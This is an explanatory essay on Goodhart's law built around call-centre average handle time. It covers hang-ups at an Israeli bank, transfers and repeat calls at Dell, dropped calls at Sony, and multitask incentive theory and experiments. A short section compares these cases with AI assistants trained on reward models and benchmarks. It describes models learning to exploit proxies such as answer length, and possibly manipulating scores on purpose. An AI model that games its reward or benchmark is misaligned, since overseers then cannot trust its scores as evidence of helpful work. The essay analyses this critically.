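# Judging Complex Work by One Number: Call-Centre Handle Time and the Scoring of AI Assistants

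## Average handle time and judging a job by one number

Average handle time is the average time that call-centre staff spend on each customer. These staff, known as agents, answer telephone calls for organisations such as banks, airlines, shops and public services. Managers have used the measure for decades to plan how many agents they need. Many have also used it to judge and pay agents, some of whom shortened their calls in ways that did not help callers. Developers of AI assistants, the chatbots and software agents built on large language models, use scores in much the same way to train their systems, and customers use them to compare products and decide what to buy. Whether this leads to the same problems is partly a question about measurement in general, and the call centre is a good place to start because its measure is so simple.

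### What the number counts

A call centre calculates average handle time by adding up talk time, hold time (when the customer waits while the agent looks something up) and after-call work (such as typing notes once the customer has gone), then dividing the total by the number of calls handled. Time in the queue before an agent picks up does not count. If an agent takes four calls with a combined 1,000 seconds of talk, 90 of hold and 110 of after-call work, the total is 1,200 seconds and the average handle time is 300 seconds, or five minutes.

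Average handle time is averaged over all calls, whether or not they solve the customer's problem. If an agent solves a problem in one 500-second call, the average for that customer is 500 seconds. If the agent gives half an answer and the customer calls back, two 260-second calls take 520 seconds in total, but the average drops to 260. If the agent in the example cut off a fifth caller after ten seconds, the average would fall from 300 seconds to 242.

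Managers watch average handle time because it drives their largest cost. Aksin, Armony and Mehrotra, in *The Modern Call Center* (2007), put agents at 60% to 80% of the operating budget of a centre that takes incoming calls. The number of agents a centre needs depends on its workload, which is calls per hour multiplied by average handle time. A centre taking 600 calls an hour at 300 seconds each has 180,000 seconds of work an hour. One agent can work 3,600 seconds an hour, so this would keep 50 agents busy without a pause. At 290 seconds a call, the workload is 174,000 seconds, enough for 48.3 agents, so cutting ten seconds from each call saves the work of 1.7 agents each hour.

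Shorter calls also benefit callers, perhaps by more than one would expect from the saving in wages. Calls arrive in bunches, so a centre needs more agents than its average workload would require, and queues lengthen steeply as agents get close to being busy all the time. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum set out the standard formula for queues of this kind, Erlang C, in their survey of the research, *Telephone Call Centers* (2003). It assumes that calls arrive at random and that nobody in the queue gives up. For the centre above, with 55 agents on the phones, the formula gives an average wait of about 23 seconds when calls last 300 seconds and about 11 seconds when they last 290. A manager who wants shorter calls is therefore not necessarily putting the budget ahead of customers, because customers in the queue wait less.

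Call centres have alternatives to handle time. First-call resolution is the share of customers whose problem an agent solves in their first call. The transfer rate is the share of calls that an agent passes to a colleague. Customer ratings come from surveys after the call. A common one is the net promoter score, which is the share of customers who give 9 or 10 out of 10 minus the share who give 0 to 6. These measures are closer to what a customer wants, but most take more work to collect. The switch that routes the calls also times every one of them. To judge whether a call had settled the matter, Gans and colleagues reported in 2003, centres usually had someone listen to a random sample. They knew of no widespread formal scheme for managing this part of the work.

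### Planning with a number and paying by it

A planner who multiplies calls by handle time is using the number as a description. If calls run long this month, the forecast goes up and the centre rosters more people. Agents have no reason to distort the figure until their bonuses or rankings depend on it. That change is easy to make because the switch can store statistics for each agent, and Gans and colleagues mention incentive pay as one use for such records. They also mention an intermediate case, in which senior managers set a whole centre the objective of cutting handle time by, say, five seconds. The planning figure is then a target for the centre, though not yet for any one person.

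In *Do You Know the Hidden Cost of AHT?*, an article for the call-centre trade, Wareham argues that average handle time is useful for judging a whole centre, where it can expose slow processes or gaps in training, but not for judging an individual agent. Agents who know they are being timed, Wareham says, will ask one question fewer or steer the customer towards ending the call a little early. Wareham bases this on a business psychologist's experience and offers no data. There is also a statistical reason for the distinction, since hard and easy calls roughly even out over thousands of customers but may not over one agent's week.

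### Where the idea came from

The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set money supply targets to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, remarked in a paper for a conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists that paper as the first to refer to "Goodhart's law". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. He also makes the often omitted point that authorities who have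 set a target want to announce success and may ignore manipulation they notice.

Steven Kerr, a management scholar, published *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* in the same year. Kerr argued that organisations often reward behaviour they do not want and fail to reward the behaviour they do want, as when a university hopes for good teaching but promotes people for research. He put part of the blame on managers' fondness for criteria they can count.

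The psychologist Donald Campbell applied the argument to public statistics. Campbell (1979), in *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, claimed that the more weight a number carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it is meant to monitor. He admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. One anecdote, about an employment office, closely resembles a call centre. When the office judged staff by the number of cases they handled, it got hasty interviews that led nowhere. Judging them by the number of people they placed in jobs was better, but staff then concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the effect before Goodhart and independently of him.

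The most widely quoted version came last, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997). In *'Improving ratings'*, a study of audit in British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Writers, including Wareham, often attribute the sentence to Goodhart, but it is more sweeping than his claim, which described a tendency. It also leaves open whether the work itself gets worse. A target can spoil a measure as a source of information even while the people chasing it improve, so a judgement about any particular case has to consider the two outcomes separately.

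### Four ways a proxy fails

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is harder to measure, as handle time is for efficient service. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which pressure to improve a proxy can make it a worse measure of its goal. These often occur together.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If a score is the goal plus some random error, choosing the highest scorers means choosing partly for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, when height is only loosely correlated with ability. Suppose skill and luck are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. Someone who scores 20 points above the average is then, on expectation, only 10 points above it in skill. Higher scorers are still better on average, so picking the top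 one is sensible. This no longer holds if enormous errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so picking the very best score is worse than picking a merely good one.

*Extremal* failure happens when pressure pushes a proxy outside the range where anyone has checked it. A wind gauge may read correctly in ordinary weather but too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its highest readings are a poor guide to wind damage.

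*Causal* failure happens when the person in charge intervenes and breaks the link between the number and the goal. If a teacher simply raises pupils' grades, the pupils learn nothing from it and the grades become a less accurate measure of what they know.

*Adversarial* failure requires a second party with its own aims. The usual example, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Whether a failure is causal or adversarial depends on who acts. It is causal if the teacher who alters the grades is also the one relying on them, but adversarial if a school bases the teacher's pay on those grades.

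Handle time is vulnerable to all four variants of Goodhart's law. Ranking agents on a single week of calls is a regressional case, because it rewards agents who happened to get easy customers. If an agent hangs up on a caller to keep their average low, that is an adversarial case.

### Better work, neglected work and gaming

A fall in handle time can mean three different things. It may be a real improvement. Some centres link their telephones to their customer database, so the caller's record appears on the agent's screen as the call arrives. The agent no longer has to ask for an account number and type it in, which shortens the call without making anyone worse off.

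A short handle time may reflect neglect of work that the number leaves out. An agent might answer the question correctly but skip the two minutes it would take to check whether the customer understood. The agent need not be dishonest to do this. Economists call it the multitask problem, in which paying for one part of a job draws effort away from the parts that earn nothing.

It may instead be gaming, which means raising the score in ways that do not serve the goal, such as transferring a caller whom the agent could have helped. Campbell's clearest example was a school experiment in Texarkana, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to questions on the final test.

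All of these produce the same lower handle time, so anyone reading a report needs a second source of evidence to tell them apart. It should be one that the agent's pay does not depend on, such as repeat calls, transfers or a recording. Neglect and gaming can also overlap, since an agent who hurries a confused customer off the phone could be doing some of both.

### How an AI assistant comes to have a score

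AI assistants have no handle time of this kind, but they are judged by other numbers, including benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand mathematics questions scored by the percentage answered correctly. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) grant that benchmarks gave the field a shared way to see progress. But they argue that one accuracy figure cannot separate a well-reasoned answer from a memorised or lucky one, and that developers optimise for any benchmark that becomes influential, until it partly measures familiarity with its own format. They would keep benchmarks and add a profile of each model, which might show that one model is more accurate than another but worse at judging when it is likely to be wrong. They argue for this position but do not test it in an experiment, so finding out how often this happens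 in practice requires looking at actual cases.

Another source is the user rating, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. People cannot rate every answer that a model produces in training, so developers commonly collect many human choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a number. In the usual design, the first answer's number minus the second's determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer the first. A difference of zero means a 50% chance, and a difference of one means about 73%.

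Developers then use this number to train the assistant through reinforcement learning. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's internal settings so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. This process is repeated many times. The score can also come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, without any human rating.

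A reward model is therefore a proxy for ratings, which are a proxy for helpfulness, and errors can enter at either step. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, because informative answers tend to be long. Training against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better, which is a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. The paper did not study adversarial failure because its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and it warned that its findings might not hold once models could.

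Both uses of handle time have counterparts in AI. A developer who only reads a benchmark score to see how a model is doing is like the planner with a roster. A score that shapes training, or settles which model a customer buys, is more like an agent's bonus. It may influence behaviour more than a bonus does, because pay only gives a person a reason to behave differently, while reinforcement learning changes the model directly. The question in each case, for a call centre or an AI company, is how much of a better score came from better work, how much from neglecting whatever the score left out, and how much from gaming. If the mixture is similar for telephone agents and AI systems, the old lessons about handle time may apply to AI too.

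## Hang-ups and repeat calls at a bank, Dell and Sony

### Ten-second calls at a bank

In 1999, computers logged every call to a small Israeli bank's call centre. About 450,000 callers asked for an agent that year, and roughly 80% got through. At most 13 regular agents, 5 agents for internet customers and a supervisor were on duty at once. In *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005) used these records to test theories about queues, and they noticed something odd in the call lengths. From January to October, 7% of conversations ended within 10 seconds, compared with 2% in November and December.

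The centre's manager had found that most of the very short calls came from agents who hung up on customers to get extra rest, and in October the centre acted to stop it. If 2% is the ordinary rate of wrong numbers and dropped lines, the other 5% comes to about 1,500 callers a month.

The average call lasted 185 seconds in the first ten months and 200 seconds in the last two. Hang-ups alone could produce a gap of that size. Suppose an agent takes 60 calls averaging 200 seconds, for a total of 12,000 seconds, then answers five more and hangs up on each after five seconds. The total is now 12,025 seconds over 65 calls, an average of 185. The average has fallen by 7.5%, but the 60 customers who were served got their answers no faster.

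Short calls account for only part of the gap, so that example matches the bank's figures a little too neatly. If the calls under 10 seconds lasted 5 seconds on average, the remaining 93% of calls in the first period must have averaged about 199 seconds, and the remaining 98% in the second period about 204. With only 2% of calls that short, the first period would have averaged about 195 seconds instead of 185. The short calls therefore explain roughly 10 of the 15 seconds, or 8 to 12 allowing for rounding in the percentages. Ordinary calls also got about five seconds longer. Perhaps some agents had been cutting callers off after 15 or 20 seconds as well, but more mundane explanations are possible. For instance, internet customers made the longest calls, and their share may have differed between the two periods.

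Brown and colleagues remark that hanging up on customers is not uncommon in call centres, and that it often comes from distorted incentive schemes, especially those that put too much weight on short calls or on the number of calls an agent handles. But they do not say that the bank they studied paid or ranked its agents this way. They say its agents hung up to get a rest, which agents might do without any bonus for it. The case is therefore strong evidence that hang-ups make an average look better, but weak evidence that a target for call length causes them.

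It also shows how misconduct can make a number unreliable for people who only want to use it for planning. A planner who expected 60 customers and allowed 185 seconds for each would roster staff for 11,100 seconds of work, but serving those customers properly takes 12,000. Brown and colleagues used only the November and December data for their own later analysis of call lengths.

### Why Dell transferred so many calls

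Dell built its business on selling computers directly to customers, so those with a faulty machine had no shop to return it to and usually had to telephone. By 2005 many of these customers were angry. Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor whose new laptop kept failing, wrote a series of blog posts about Dell's service that drew wide press coverage. Dell's score on the American Customer Satisfaction Index, an independent survey, fell from 79 to 74 in a year. Dell then put Richard Hunter, who had run its factories, in charge of customer service.

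In a BusinessWeek interview excerpted in *Dell Focuses on Customer Service* (Elfenbein, 2006), Hunter said that Dell had become "efficient but quite ineffective", with rules for agents that served cost rather than the customer. Agents were transferring close to 45% of calls. Consumers made about half a million calls a week, so about 225,000 went to a second agent, who might be in another country.

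Pressure to keep calls short could produce transfers like these. Suppose one agent transfers a caller after two minutes and a second agent solves the problem in ten. If the centre counts each agent's part as a separate call, the average is six minutes, although the customer has spent twelve minutes on the phone plus the wait in between. If the first agent had solved the problem in ten minutes, the average would have been ten.

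The fullest account of such incentives at Dell comes from Sen (2009), in *Identifying System-Wide Contact Center Cost Reduction Opportunities Through Lean, Customer-Focused IT Metrics*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sen spent seven months inside Dell, interviewed 48 employees and listened to recorded calls. One standard measure there was cost per call, the total cost divided by the number of calls. Sen calls it easy to game, since agents rewarded on it have a reason to be abrupt and to transfer callers before solving anything. Agents judged only on how many cases they close in a day can send a customer to another queue and mark the case as resolved. Outside firms ran some of Dell's call centres. Dell paid them by the call, and some contracts added a fee for lowering the cost per call, so the firms earned most by handling many short calls.

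Hunter gave a different explanation for the 45%. Dell had set up separate phone queues for each kind of product and customer, such as one for consumers with a Dimension desktop and another for small businesses with the same machine. A customer with a laptop could easily reach a desktop technician, who then had to transfer the call. Lean Blog's *Once Again, Dell is Not TPS* (2006) quotes a BusinessWeek article reporting that many agents had training in only one type of problem and that Hunter planned to train them in more, as Dell did with its factory workers. Dell also admitted on its customer blog that agents had to transfer calls because each could see only a small piece of the business.

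Dell's later changes give this explanation some support. The company simplified its telephone menus, adjusted its speech-recognition software for customers who say "laptop" where Dell says "Inspiron", and encouraged callers to enter a code that identified their machine. Dell's *The Telephone System… Getting It Right* reported about 15,000 fewer transfers a week than three months earlier. None of these changes affected agents' pay, so at least some transfers must have come from bad routing. But 15,000 is only about 7% of 225,000, which leaves most of the problem unexplained.

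Both causes were probably at work. Sen's argument rests on interviews, recorded calls and reasoning about incentives, and the thesis gives no count of unnecessary transfers. Hunter had an obvious reason to blame the system he had inherited, though he also had access to Dell's figures. Checking whether agents in the same queue transferred more callers when their own averages were running high could separate the two explanations, since bad routing would not produce that pattern. Hunter also blamed cost-driven rules for the state of the service as a whole, and cited the specialised queues as his example. If he was right, the pressure for cheap calls may have caused transfers even where every agent behaved well, because managers had already responded to it by setting up those queues.

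### The repeat calls behind Dell's average

Sen's main complaint about handle time was that it stops at the end of each call, even though the customer's problem may continue. To follow customers beyond a single call, the thesis linked Dell's records for one group of consumer computers sold between February and May 2008. The records covered about 597,000 contacts (mostly calls, online chats and emails) concerning about 181,000 computers.

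Only 36% of the customers in these records contacted Dell just once, and the mean was 3.3 contacts. The 12% with seven or more contacts accounted for 39% of all contacts. One customer had 201 contacts with 158 different agents over 81 days, and spent 95 hours in conversation and 12 hours in queues. Sen warns that the thesis uses altered figures to protect Dell's confidential information, so they are better evidence that a few customers generate a large share of the work than they are of any exact percentage.

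The count of 3.3 also depends on what counts as a single problem. Sen treated everything that happened to a customer during the period as one experience, even if a battery failed in March and a screen in May. Dell considered a problem resolved if the customer did not get in touch again for seven days. By that rule, the same customers had about 320,000 separate problems, or 1.9 contacts per problem. That is probably too low, because a customer who tried a suggested repair for eight days before calling back would count as one success followed by a new problem, and so would a customer who gave up on Dell for a week and then tried again. The true figure is probably between 1.9 and 3.3.

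Even the lower figure leaves a lot of repeated work. Sen estimates that Dell would save 90% of its contact-centre costs if it could settle everything in a single contact. This looks too high, because by the thesis's own numbers contacts would fall by only 70%, from 597,000 to 181,000, and each one would presumably take longer.

Sen also found that Dell had about 27,000 agents and that customers who called again almost always reached a new one, which helps explain why agents had so little reason to worry about repeat calls. An agent who gave a quick half-answer got the benefit of a short call, while the follow-up went on another agent's record. Customers found this tiresome because they had to explain their problem from the beginning each time.

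Dell had a similar problem with its figures for waiting times. In autumn 2005 the average time to answer a call rose to about ten minutes, which managers thought poor but tolerable. They looked at individual calls only after many complaints from customers, and Dell later called the average "very misleading" because a large share of callers had waited more than half an hour. Hunter's figures do not fit this well. He told BusinessWeek that 3,000 callers a week had waited that long in November, which is under 1% of half a million calls. The two statements may refer to different weeks or different groups of callers.

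### Longer calls under a new policy

Under Hunter, Dell reversed several of its cost cuts. It restored the free telephone number it had removed from its website to discourage calls, and went back to helping customers with their operating systems for free. It also hired more agents and adopted a measure called "Resolve in One", the share of surveyed customers who said their problem was solved in a single contact. Dell used this measure to judge both individual agents and the service as a whole.

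According to The Customer Institute, a blog on customer service, Hunter said in a webcast that the average technical-support call had lengthened from 22 to 32 minutes, while first-call resolution had risen from 44% to 65%. The blog is a weak source. Its author was repeating another blogger's report of remarks by Hunter, who had left Dell by then and was describing his own record. It also gives no dates for the two sets of figures and does not explain how Dell decided that a first call had resolved a problem. The calculation below assumes the figures are right.

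Judged by handle time alone, this made performance much worse, since calls became 45% longer. To estimate the effect on total work, suppose that each call has the same chance *p* of solving the problem, independent of earlier calls, and that customers keep calling until it is solved. A customer then needs 1/*p* calls on average. If each call takes *t* minutes, agents spend an average of *t*/*p* minutes per solved problem.

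| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average call | 22 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Chance that a call solves the problem | 44% | 65% |
| Calls per solved problem | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Agents' time per solved problem | 50 minutes | 49 minutes |
| Problems still unsolved after two calls | 31% | 12% |

So Dell's agents would have spent almost exactly as long on each solved problem as before, while customers would have joined the queue fewer times and been less likely to need a third call. In *Above All Else—Fix My Problem*, another post on Dell's blog, Deering reports that about 85% of customers were satisfied when Dell solved their problem in one or two calls, but only about 50% when it took more. Combining those percentages with the table suggests that satisfaction would have risen from about 74% to 81%.

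The assumption that every call has an equal chance of solving the problem is too simple. Easy problems tend to be solved on the first call, so the customers who call back have harder ones. If later calls were only half as likely to succeed as the first, agents would spend 78 minutes per solved problem before the change and 66 after it, which strengthens the case for longer calls. But customers may also give up. In the extreme case where nobody with an unsolved problem called back, Dell's agents would spend 22 minutes per customer before the change and 32 after it. Short calls may therefore be cheaper for a company that looks only at this quarter's costs and is willing to lose those customers.

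There are other reasons to be careful about crediting the longer calls. *Applying Lean Enterprise Principles to Optimize Delivery of Customer Service* (McClellan, 2008), another MIT thesis based on a project inside Dell, links a marked improvement in Dell's survey scores to hiring agents with better technical and communication skills. Better agents would solve more problems at any call length. Hunter said the whole recovery cost $150 million, which paid for many changes at once. Other figures do not clearly confirm his success either. Sen's figure for customers with a single contact, from just after Hunter left, is 36%, far below 65%, although Sen's altered numbers cover several months of each customer's dealings with Dell and so measure something stricter. Dell's score on the American Customer Satisfaction Index rose in 2006 and fell again in 2007, while Hunter was reporting rising scores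 in Dell's own surveys. The index also reflects prices and the computers themselves, so it is an imperfect check on the call centres.

The policy did not last. Dell had set out in March 2007 to cut $3 billion in costs, and Hunter retired early in 2008. Parts of the company then stopped surveying customer satisfaction to save money. Sen counts three swings at Dell in ten years between spending heavily on satisfaction and cutting costs hard, and attributes them to delays. Better service takes time to reach all the call centres and more time for customers to notice, but its cost appears in the next quarterly report. Executives see the expense before the benefit and cancel the programme. Handle time remains available after such cuts because the telephone system records it anyway.

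### Dropped calls at Sony

The link between time pressure and bad service is mostly an inference at Dell, but an unnamed executive who took over customer service at Sony reported hearing time pressure lead to bad service. The account appears in CCW Digital's *The Unintended Call Center Consequences of the KPI Average Handle Time* (a KPI, or key performance indicator, is a number managers use to judge performance).

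Sony's customers said that the call centre had solved their problem at the first attempt less than half the time. The managers had this figure and readily showed it to their new boss. But when he or she asked which numbers they reviewed regularly, they named the number of calls, their length, the cost per minute and the total cost. They also measured every agent's call times at every site, and agents feared appearing on "the list" of those who took too long. While listening to calls, the new boss noticed that some agents began to hurry as they approached the suggested limit. Some hung up on calls that had run too long so that the system would show a time within the expected average.

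Agents at Sony had already put work into the calls they dropped, whereas those at the bank got rid of callers almost at once. Dropping a long call partway through can also have a larger effect on the average. Nine calls of 5 minutes and one of 35 average 8 minutes. If the agent drops the long call after 10 minutes, the average falls to 5.5. If the customer rings back and is cut off after another 10 minutes, the average over all eleven calls is still only 5.9. Customers with the most difficult problems suffer, and whatever the agent had learned about the fault before dropping the call may be lost.

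The executive told staff to take care of customers however long it took, but managers still reviewed call times every month, alongside the customer measures. Sony hired a new senior manager, invested in better tools and reference material so that agents could find answers faster, and passed major problems to more expert technicians. The executive reports that "customer facing performance" rose by more than 50% and that costs fell.

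The executive's account of dropped calls is more trustworthy than the account of the recovery. The executive listened to calls, describes specific behaviour, and had no obvious reason to invent something so embarrassing to Sony. Even so, a new boss gains from describing a mess on arrival, and the account includes no figures for how many agents dropped calls or how often. The recovery is the executive's own achievement, described afterwards in a trade publication. "More than 50%" could refer to first-time solutions, which would mean a rise from just under half to nearly three-quarters, or to some other score. New tools and a new manager also arrived along with the new priorities, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from putting less emphasis on handle time.

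### A worker paid partly by handle time

Unlike these accounts, ZNetwork's *Your call to customer service can make or break my paycheck* comes from an agent. It is the full text of an article she wrote anonymously. According to Truthdig's *Why Your Call 'Is Very Important' to a Customer Service Worker*, she worked for an American telecommunications company, and The Guardian first published the article.

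The worker took 50 to 60 calls a shift and had earned $18,000 to $21,000 a year in hourly wages at several companies. Monthly bonuses could add several hundred dollars, which went on things like car repairs and children's clothes. Handle time was one of the most important measures used to set those bonuses. She writes that her employers could save tens of thousands of dollars if everyone took two or three seconds off the average, but that a single needy customer could ruin an agent's figures for the day.

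Suppose an agent takes 55 calls in a day, and 54 of them last the usual five minutes but one lasts 40. The long call raises the day's average by 38 seconds. To bring the average back to five minutes, the agent would have to take 39 seconds off each of the other 54 calls, or find a way to avoid the long one.

She describes doing the latter. She writes that agents learn to "work the system" by transferring customers whose technical problems they could have helped with, to save a few seconds. These agents know they are gaming the measure. Managers tended to ignore it as long as an agent's numbers were good and the agent did not plainly break the rules, because the managers' own pay depended on the same numbers.

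The design of the bonus made matters worse in two ways. The bonus came in steps, so one call could turn a $700 bonus into a $70 one. An agent just short of a step at the end of the month may gain hundreds of dollars by transferring a single call, while an agent well clear of a step has little to gain from a shortcut. The company also raised its targets once enough agents had met them. An agent who found an honest way to work faster would earn more only until the target rose, and would then have to find another way.

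Her employers also used other measures, which caused their own problems. Agents had to offer products on every call and could lose the bonus if nobody bought, so they became pushy and learned exactly which sales counted. At some companies, customer surveys also affected pay. One customer's rating is a very noisy measure of an agent's work, but a single bad one could cut a bonus from $1,000 to $200, even if the customer was angry only with the company.

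This is the most direct evidence of motive in any of these cases, because the worker says what she and her colleagues did and that they did it for the bonus. But it is a single anonymous account, written to make a case about low pay, and nobody can check it against call records, so it cannot establish how common such transfers were. Her bonus also depended on sales and surveys, so her account doesn't show how differently she would have worked if her employers had dropped handle time and kept everything else the same. Finding out would require an employer or a researcher to change how people are paid while leaving the rest of the job alone.

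## Experiments that paid workers for quantity alone

Economists have run experiments in factories, laboratories and call centres in which workers were paid for quantity alone. Most of these experiments tested a theory of why many employers pay a flat wage even where they could easily count what each worker produces.

### Measured and unmeasured effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled the multitask problem mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is a teacher responsible for basic skills, which a test can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. For a call-centre agent, the measured task might be getting through calls, and the unmeasured one making sure each customer's problem is solved.

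The worker puts effort *t*₁ into the measured task and *t*₂ into the unmeasured task. The employer sees only *x* = *t*₁ + ε, where ε is random noise such as a run of difficult callers. The employer pays β + α*x*, a fixed wage β plus a bonus at rate α. *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) is the tiredness and boredom that the effort causes the worker. The worker raises *t*₁ until the bonus for a little more effort would only just make up for the added tiredness and boredom. The bonus doesn't reward *t*₂, so the worker raises it only until a little more would become unpleasant. The worker still does some unmeasured work, because the model assumes that people are happy to work up to a point without a bonus.

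A higher α draws more effort into *t*₁. If the tasks compete, so that working harder at one makes the other more tiring, *t*₂ falls. Let *C*₁₂ be the amount by which a little more *t*₁ raises the cost of the next bit of *t*₂, and let *C*₂₂ be the amount by which *t*₂ raises its own. Each extra unit of measured effort then displaces *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ units of unmeasured effort, and the best bonus rate is

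α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the employer gains from a little more of each kind of effort. The top line is the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. The bottom line allows for risk. A noisy measure (large σ²) makes pay unpredictable, and the employer has to compensate a worker who dislikes that (large *r*). *C*₁₁ is the counterpart of *C*₂₂ for measured effort.

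Suppose the measure has no noise, so the formula's denominator is 1, and an extra unit of speed is worth 4 to the employer and an extra unit of care is worth 6. If the tasks did not compete, the best bonus rate would be 4. If each extra unit of speed displaces half a unit of care, the best rate is 4 − 3 = 1. If it displaces two-thirds of a unit, the best rate is zero, even though speed is valuable and the employer can measure it perfectly. The best rate can also exceed 4, because an agent who learns the customer database well may be both quicker and more accurate. *C*₁₂ is then negative, and rewarding speed also improves quality.

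In a more extreme case, the best bonus is zero. This happens when the worker cares only about total effort, *t*₁ + *t*₂, not how it is divided. Any bonus for *t*₁, however small, then makes it worth moving all effort there. If the job is worthless without some *t*₂, the employer does better with a fixed wage, because a worker who earns the same either way will divide the effort as the employer asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose completion date is easy to measure but whose courtesy and attention to detail are not. They use the result to explain why contracts for commercial buildings, where buyers can specify and check quality, often reward finishing on time, while home remodelling contracts rarely do, even though delays are common.

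Few real workers would abandon half their job for a penny, so this is a limiting case. Many organisations also ignore the advice. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) points out that explicit rewards tend to go to whatever is easiest to measure even when an organisation's stated goals are broader, as when firms that profess environmental and social goals rely almost entirely on share-based pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest instead giving the measurable tasks to one worker with a strong bonus and the rest to another with a weak bonus or none. A call centre could separate balance enquiries from complaints in this way, but Dell's specialised queues show that dividing up the work can itself cause transfers.

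### Baker's angle between value and measure

George Baker, an economist at Harvard Business School, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In his version, the measure rewards the wrong mixture of effort even if the tasks do not compete and the worker does not mind risk.

Write the worker's efforts as *a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂). Their value to the employer is *f*·*a* = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂, and the measured score is *g*·*a* = *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂. Effort costs the worker half of |*a*|², where |*a*|² = *a*₁² + *a*₂². With a bonus of *b* per point of score, the worker does best by choosing *a* = *bg*, which means putting effort into each task in proportion to its weight in the score. The total gain, value minus the cost of effort, is then *b*(*f*·*g*) − ½*b*²|*g*|². It is largest when

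*b* = (|*f*|/|*g*|) cos θ

where θ is the angle between *f* and *g* drawn as arrows. At this rate the gain is ½|*f*|²cos²θ. If the employer could simply dictate the right efforts, it would be ½|*f*|². The best possible bonus therefore captures a fraction cos²θ of what is available.

If *f* = (1, 3) and *g* = (1, 0), care is worth three times as much as speed, but only speed counts towards the score. The formula gives a bonus rate of 1, and the worker chooses *a* = (1, 0), which produces a value of 1 at a cost of ½, for a gain of ½. The ideal efforts are (1, 3), which produce a value of 10 at a cost of 5, for a gain of 5. The best bonus therefore captures a tenth of the possible gain. If the rate rises to 2, the worker chooses (2, 0), which has a value of 2 and a cost of 2, so the gain falls to zero.

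Handle time may be worse than this, because careful help usually lengthens a call and so lowers the agent's score. If *g* = (3, −1), the arrows are at right angles and the best bonus is zero. With any positive bonus, the agent would choose a negative amount of care, which could mean cutting customers off, and the harm would exactly cancel the value of the extra speed.

Baker first described the problem as one of circumstances that a worker can see and an employer can't. An agent can tell that one caller needs two minutes and the next needs ten, but average handle time doesn't distinguish between them. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that this is mathematically the same as failing to distinguish between two tasks. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) reviews such models as "get what you pay for" problems.

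### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

These models are hard to test because a researcher needs good data on quality, but if an employer has the same data and workers know it, quality is no longer the part of the job the employer can't observe. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, avoided this problem by hiring inspectors without telling the workers.

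Between 2009 and 2012, researchers ran nine sessions with 126 workers at five firms in Fujian province that made products such as clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The workers did simple individual jobs such as packing. Managers recorded how much each person produced but checked no more than 5% of the output for faults, and kept no record of who had made a faulty item. Each session began with a few hours of normal work. Half of the workers then received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and the other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups swapped in the next round. During the sessions, inspectors checked every item out of the workers' sight and recorded who had made it.

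Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised hourly output by about 16% and the defect rate by an estimated 72%. Defects were rare, so the second figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Workers made about 1.2% of all possible mistakes with the letter alone and about 1.6% with the bonus, a rise of a third. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. The 72% estimate comes from a statistical model that uses logarithms. A quarter of the hourly records had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so Hong and colleagues added a tiny number to every record. They say the size of that number made no difference to their results, but the size of the fall in quality is still less certain than the fall itself.

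The bonus increased both good output and defects. Under the encouraging letter, workers made about 12 mistakes for every 1,000 chances to make one. In the same time under the bonus, they would have had about 1,160 chances and made about 19 mistakes. Hong and colleagues confirm that output rose even after subtracting defects. Whether the gain was worthwhile depends on how much a faulty alarm costs once it reaches a customer, and on the cost of the bonus, which added roughly 40% to base pay for 16% more output.

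The results differed greatly between hourly and piece-rate workers. Those who normally earned an hourly wage produced 29% more with the bonus than with the letter alone, and their defect rate rose by 97%. Those who normally earned piece rates produced only about 4% more, with no statistically significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues suggest that piece-rate workers were already close to their limit. But the factories chose the kind of base pay and the workers did different jobs, so other differences between the factories could explain the results.

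The encouraging letter alone raised output by a surprisingly large amount, about 9% over normal working. When Hong and colleagues compared workers with their own earlier records, they found no significant rise in defects. Evidently these workers could speed up somewhat without getting careless, but the bonus made them speed up so much that they did.

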